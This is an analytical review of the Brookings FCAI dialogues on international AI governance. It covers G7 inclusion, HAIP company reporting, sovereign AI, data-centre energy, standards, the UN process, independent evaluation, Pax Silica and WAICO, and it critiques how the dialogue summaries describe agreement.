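The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI examined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD and G20 principles and the declarations of the first two AI safety summits. Only the seven G7 members had joined all of them. Another 118 countries had joined none, including 48 of the 54 in the African group and 25 of the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean. The advisory body also reported that developing countries hosted none of the world's top 100 computing clusters capable of training large AI models.

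Kerry thought it made sense for the G7 to lead, because AI had advanced furthest in its member countries and small, like-minded groups move faster. He also thought the count understated participation. All UN members had taken part in adopting UNESCO's recommendations on AI ethics, which the sample excluded, and the G7 invites African leaders to its summits. Both corrections are fair, but invited guests have less influence than members, and the governments in the Hiroshima Friends Group endorsed a code that the G7 had already written.

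In 2025 the four authors conceded that the G7 needed to reach more governments and that poorer countries needed better access to standards bodies. They thought the UN had an essential role in spreading access to AI, as long as it worked with development banks, companies and other donors. By then, the General Assembly had declined to back a fund for AI capacity under the UN Secretariat. The US had instead announced a $100 million programme, with $30 million from foreign aid and the rest from AI companies in money or credits.

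### Africa and Latin America in the dialogues

FCAI has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its seven governments can argue for including poorer countries but cannot represent them, and the interests of the two groups sometimes differ. Kerry and colleagues acknowledge one such difference when they write that some people in countries with AI worry about existential risk, while "most with little AI see not deploying it as the existential risk".

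Participants did raise the challenge of inclusion themselves. Brookings describes it as a common thread in their feedback on the Global Digital Compact in March 2023, one of the few views in the record that it clearly attributes to them. The June 2023 dialogue included a presentation on Brazil's draft AI law. In February 2024 participants discussed the AI strategies of the African Union and six African countries, including Nigeria and Tanzania. They also considered how to involve the Global South more in making their own AI policies. The Latin American session covered Argentina, Brazil, Colombia and Mexico.

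Brookings does not disclose whether officials from these countries attended, or whether any FCAI government promised to do something differently. The Latin American session came 15 days after the 2025 paper, too late to influence it. The African session could have influenced the paper, which discusses the African Union's strategy but doesn't connect it to the dialogue.

A month after the African session, the OECD and the African Union held their own closed dialogue on AI in Paris. According to the Datasphere Initiative's *Data and AI for development. Takeaways from the OECD-AU AI Dialogue*, the UK government sponsored it. FCAI participants had discussed this sort of outreach, but planning for the two-day meeting probably began before that discussion.

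Levy Daniel made a more specific request in *Regional cooperation crucial for AI safety and governance in Latin America* (2025), a Brookings commentary published twelve days before the Latin American dialogue. She found that the EU's AI Act had shaped most of the region's AI bills, and wanted Latin American initiatives to be able to join the safety institutes' network. Several FCAI governments belong to that network and could help. Funding is harder to secure. At a Brookings event in October 2025, a speaker on Asia called for multilateral funds to support AI in middle powers, a year after the General Assembly had turned down the UN version of such a fund.

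## The dialogues of 2025 and 2026 and their published summaries

Brookings has published the briefing guides for the four dialogues held between November 2025 and July 2026, and anonymised summaries of the discussions at the last three. The public record of each of the two dialogues before those four is a couple of sentences, although the organisers later wrote long reports on the same subjects.

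### Company reports under the Hiroshima AI Process

The dialogue of May 27, 2025 was about the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP). Companies that choose to take part answer 39 questions about how they govern AI and manage its risks, and the OECD publishes their answers. Brookings writes that participants in the dialogue gave initial reactions and raised questions for the future. The OECD had launched the framework in February and published the first 19 company reports in early May, so participants could already have read some, although Brookings calls the framework "upcoming".

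Four current or former FCAI staff later helped study the first round of reports. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) used 24 company reports, 110 survey responses and interviews in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, and did not list the dialogue as evidence. They found the reports hard to compare, although comparison was one of the framework's aims. Companies could choose their own format, and the reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one focused on models.

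The same freedom let firms with fewer than ten employees take part alongside large developers. Nine of the 24 organisations were Japanese and seven were American. None came from Australia, Singapore or the UK, though officials from all three attend FCAI.

### National control of AI

On July 23, 2025, participants discussed "sovereign AI", meaning a country's efforts to control the AI it depends on. They considered open and proprietary models, and what countries could do at each layer of the "AI stack", which runs from minerals, energy and chips up to models and applications. The same day, the White House released a plan to export complete packages of American AI technology.

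Three months later, FCAI took up the subject again at a public conference in Washington. According to Brookings' *The American AI Stack and the World*, Pablo Chavez of the Center for a New American Security counted over 100 sovereign AI projects since the launch of ChatGPT. He said the projects did not aim for complete self-sufficiency. He and Samm Sacks of Yale talked about "managed interdependence".

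This phrase became the main recommendation of a report by FCAI's leaders the following February. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI sovereignty possible?*, argue that almost no country can control the whole stack. They want governments to work out what they depend on at each layer, find more than one supplier, and use standards and purchasing rules to keep their systems portable. They thank Chavez and Sacks for their input to the report and to unnamed "events that informed it", so the link between the conference and the report is fairly clear. The July dialogue may have been another of those events, but the organisers do not say.

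The report came out during the India AI Impact Summit. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), a commentary published after the summit, says that many conversations there "resonated" with the report's recommendations. This is Brookings' view of its own work, and delegates could have reached similar opinions without reading the report.

### Energy for data centres

The November 18, 2025 dialogue covered the electricity and water that AI data centres use, and what international policy could do about it. In the briefing guide, Tanner and colleagues estimate that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5 percent of the world's total. The International Energy Agency expects them to use 945 terawatt-hours by 2030. Their share of electricity demand can be much higher locally, reaching nearly 80 percent in Dublin. A company can build a data centre in two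 or three years, but in established European and North American hubs it waits seven to ten years on average for a large new grid connection.

Some of these numbers are unreliable. Tanner and colleagues also cite an estimate that data centres could use 1,050 terawatt-hours by 2026, which is more than the agency expects in 2030. Companies' own figures are even harder to compare. Google reported that a median text prompt to its Gemini apps used 0.26 millilitres of water, while the French developer Mistral reported 45 millilitres for a typical response from its assistant. Part of the gap arises because Mistral also counted making and transporting the hardware, so a regulator could not use the two figures to decide which system was more efficient.

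Most international frameworks on the subject are voluntary. The main exception in the guide is the EU AI Act, which some lawyers read as requiring developers of general-purpose models to report energy use. Tanner and colleagues conclude that companies need to report more openly and consistently. Brookings published only the topics participants discussed, so it is unknown whether they agreed. Answers to a question in the guide about how participants' own governments were dealing with AI's energy demands would have allowed a useful comparison of the seven governments.

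### Growth and fairness

On March 31, 2026, participants discussed whether AI can raise productivity fast enough to lift living standards while spreading the gains widely. The studies in Brookings' briefing guide had mixed results. Customer support workers who used an AI tool resolved 15 percent more issues per hour, and novices gained the most. But in a randomised trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. That trial tested tools from early 2025, so it is weak evidence about current ones. In a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, about 70 percent of firms used AI, but about 90 percent reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years.

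Adoption figures depend heavily on the survey question. Eurostat found that 20 percent of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025. The US figure for February 2026 was 17.5 percent, but it covered only use in the previous two weeks. Participants agreed that such counts are inadequate because a firm whose staff occasionally use a chatbot counts the same as one that has rebuilt its production around AI. They wanted indicators of how deeply firms use AI and what they gain from it. The organisers had already made much the same criticism in the guide, so their framing may have encouraged this agreement.

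Participants disagreed more about industrial policy. One thought that most of AI's economic value would come from its users rather than its producers, and warned governments against favouring particular industries. Several others doubted that governments should pick "strategic sectors" at all. Defenders of the idea replied that support for one sector can benefit others. This was a practical question for at least one FCAI government, since the EU already had a strategy for promoting AI in strategic sectors. A participant explained the EU's approach at the session, but readers can't tell whether this was an EU official or someone else, such as a researcher from CEPS.

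### Anchors and hooks

In their 2025 paper, the organisers argued for a network of existing bodies instead of a single global body. At the next dialogue, participants discussed a practical problem with that idea, which was how people would find their way around the network.

Tanner and colleagues date this dialogue to April 26, 2026. That date is probably wrong, because it was a Sunday and the dialogues on the official list appear to have taken place on weekdays. The list cannot be used to check the date because in mid-June it still ended with the March session. The July guide refers to anchors and hooks as a subject of "the last FCAI Dialogue", which confirms the order of the sessions but not the day.

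Participants discussed *Decoding AI Governance*, a draft toolkit that the nonprofit Partnership on AI published with Microsoft. Its "stack" sorts policy instruments by how abstract they are, with international declarations at the top, laws in the middle and technical standards at the bottom. Its "map" also sorts them by subject, such as transparency or safety, which shows, for example, where there are many laws but few standards.

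The third tool describes how the instruments on the map connect. An anchor is an instrument that provides "foundational context" for other efforts, and a hook builds from an anchor to another layer or subject. One instrument can play both roles. Tanner and colleagues use the HAIP reporting framework as their example. It is an anchor for other instruments on identifying and managing risk, so a government could start from its questions instead of writing new ones. It acts as a hook when someone connects it to the transparency duties in the EU AI Act. A company might then reuse parts of its HAIP report in the documents that EU law requires.

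Participants worried about "anchor inflation", in which too many instruments are called anchors and the label stops being useful. They thought the OECD's AI principles and definition came close to being a universal anchor. They also cited the HAIP framework, though it has a weaker claim to being an anchor. Only 24 organisations had submitted reports under it by late November 2025, and the texts that G7 leaders adopted in June 2026, a month after the reporting framework was updated, did not mention HAIP.

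The most practical suggestion was to match the requirements of different frameworks line by line. A firm that followed its national framework could then see how much of the G7 code or ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI, it already met. The 2021 progress report had proposed something similar, a shared table of how each country classifies AI risks. Participants also asked for versions of the toolkit for sectors such as health care and finance, and for regular updates.

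Tanner and colleagues disclose Microsoft's donations to Brookings in their publications on energy and on the summer's summits, but not in their publication on this session, which has the closest link to Microsoft.

### Human rights in technical standards

Participants disagreed about whether technical standards should contain human rights requirements. One argued that standards are strong because they are not political instruments, and that countries would stop agreeing on standards that became political. Another replied that people who write standards must pay attention to human rights frameworks, constitutional commitments and international law.

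The dispute matters most where standards help firms comply with the law, as they do under the EU AI Act. Suppose a committee writes a standard for testing hiring software. The committee can describe how to compare the software's rejection rates for women and men without taking much of a political position. But if it also sets the largest acceptable difference, it is deciding what counts as discrimination, which is normally a job for legislators and courts.

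Another participant said that systems need to be technically interoperable, so that they can exchange and use information, but that laws need only be compatible, which leaves countries room to make different choices. Anyone who confuses the two may present a contested policy as a technical necessity. On this view, a shared standard could define the measurement and each country could set its own limit. That would not satisfy people who want a common minimum of protection everywhere, and the measurement would not be entirely neutral, since someone still has to choose which groups to compare.

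Some participants said that civil society and small organisations have trouble taking part in ISO's work, and that the EU's standards may become the global norm even though outsiders can hardly influence them. If human rights groups are mostly absent from its meetings, a committee may overlook their concerns without deciding to exclude politics.

One participant also proposed broad agreement on high-risk actions that AI agents (systems that act on a user's behalf) should never take, with automatic guardrails that leave a record for auditors. The idea resembles the list of prohibited uses that the organisers proposed in 2021, but it would apply to individual actions by the software and would be easier to revise.

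### A mixed verdict on the UN

The dialogue of July 23, 2026 followed six weeks of summits, including the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on July 6 and 7 and open to all 193 member states. According to Tanner and colleagues, several FCAI participants took a "glass-half-full" view of the UN meeting. More than one considered it the first genuine opportunity for governments of the Global South to shape global AI governance. Others thought the talks had been abstract and the next steps unclear, partly because of leadership changes at the UN.

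The mandates give the sceptics some support. The UN's scientific panel on AI has three years to work, but the General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session of the dialogue, in New York in May 2027. Governments also want different things from the process than other groups. In consultations before the Geneva meeting, which drew over 1,500 written submissions, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most others put safety first.

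Participants expected little from the General Assembly that September unless the US and China cooperated on specific problems, such as how to respond to incidents involving open-weight models. One speaker thought the UN could at best coordinate existing institutions, like the conductor of an orchestra, rather than create new frameworks. The organisers, who chose which remarks to report, had argued for roughly that role in their 2025 paper.

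### Evaluators outside the safety institutes

The July participants "generally agreed" that AI needs independent evaluators beyond the government safety institutes, and more data on how systems behave in real use. They were concerned that outsiders know little about how leading developers manage risk internally beyond what the companies publish. They suggested separating what companies should tell everyone from what they should tell only evaluators and public institutions. This could make companies more willing to share sensitive details, but the public would have to trust the evaluators.

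American policy had made the question more pressing. An executive order of June 2, 2026 set up a voluntary scheme that gives the government up to 30 days' access to advanced models before release. But the order does not directly mention testing, and it gives only a consultative role to NIST, which houses the centre that serves as the American counterpart of the safety institutes. That centre had separate testing agreements with five developers, and Tanner and colleagues could not say whether these would be connected to the voluntary scheme.

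Several participants wanted continuous assessment because models change after release. The group left the timing of evaluations open, as a possible subject for a later dialogue. The summary does not cover who would pay the evaluators or whether developers could refuse them access, both of which would affect the evaluators' independence.

### Pax Silica and China's new organisation

Pax Silica is an American initiative to secure supply chains for semiconductors, AI and rare earths. It began in December 2025 with a nonbinding declaration and had 24 signatories after a second summit in June 2026. China's project is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang proposed in 2025 as a way for countries to cooperate on innovation. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement at a Shanghai conference that ended three days before the FCAI session.

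Several participants asked what Pax Silica had to offer, since it had no public framework or roadmap. Some criticism concerned money; the State Department was planning three awards of between $1 million and $50 million each, partly to speed up shipments of chips and minerals, with a pilot at Panama's ports. Participants also heard that, after the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5, many signatories wanted assurances that they would keep access to advanced American models. This is a serious problem for an alliance built on secure supply, because a partner's access could depend on a US government decision.

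Speakers were at least as doubtful about WAICO. They said it had few high-level signatories, no Western members and few African ones, and described it as more an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. One suggestion was that China had done more to help other countries develop AI by releasing open models than through diplomacy. This seems plausible, since developers can download a model without waiting for a new organisation to start work. But these were outsiders' first impressions, as the WAICO agreement had been signed only days earlier and none of the FCAI governments belonged to it.

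Several participants also feared that the two projects together would encourage people to see AI governance as a contest between two blocs. The published title, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, makes a stronger claim, which is the organisers' conclusion rather than the participants'.

### How the summaries word agreement

The three summaries use a range of phrases to indicate support for a view:

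| Wording | Dialogue | View |
|---|---|---|
| "Participants generally agreed" | July 2026 | AI needs independent evaluation beyond the safety institutes |
| "Participants broadly agreed" | March 2026 | Policymakers need better data |
| "several participants" | July 2026 | It is unclear what Pax Silica offers |
| "more than one participant" | July 2026 | Geneva was the Global South's first genuine opportunity to shape AI governance |
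| "One participant" | April 2026 | Standards should not become political |
| "It was suggested" | July 2026 | China helps other countries more through open models than through diplomacy |

The summaries give no numbers with these phrases and no attendance figures, so "several" could mean a quarter of the participants or far fewer. "Generally agreed" may mean that most people spoke in favour, or that a few did and nobody objected. Officials in particular may keep quiet about a proposal when their government has no position on it, and a summary can easily present that silence as agreement. In the dispute over human rights, one side is "one participant" and the other is "the counterpoint", so readers cannot tell which view had more support.

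In the three summaries, the organisers identify only one speaker as an official, who described a hands-off approach to regulation in the April session. The summaries do not show whether any official supported independent evaluation, or whether Americans were present when participants criticised Pax Silica. EU officials' opinion of Pax Silica would have been especially interesting, because the EU had joined it a month earlier.

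The highlights of a summary can also be more strongly worded than its body. At the top of the April summary, Tanner and colleagues write that participants "agreed" that fragmentation can cause problems without deliberate mapping and coordination. In the body, they report broad agreement only on a different point, that the growing number of instruments is not in itself the problem. They state the point about mapping there without attributing it to anyone. Participants may well have agreed with both points, but the organisers had an interest in the one about mapping because mapping followed from their own 2025 recommendations.

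Brookings does not appear to have published anything about a dialogue after July 23, 2026. This is only weak evidence that the forum has not met since, because the guide for the November 2025 session took almost five months to come out.
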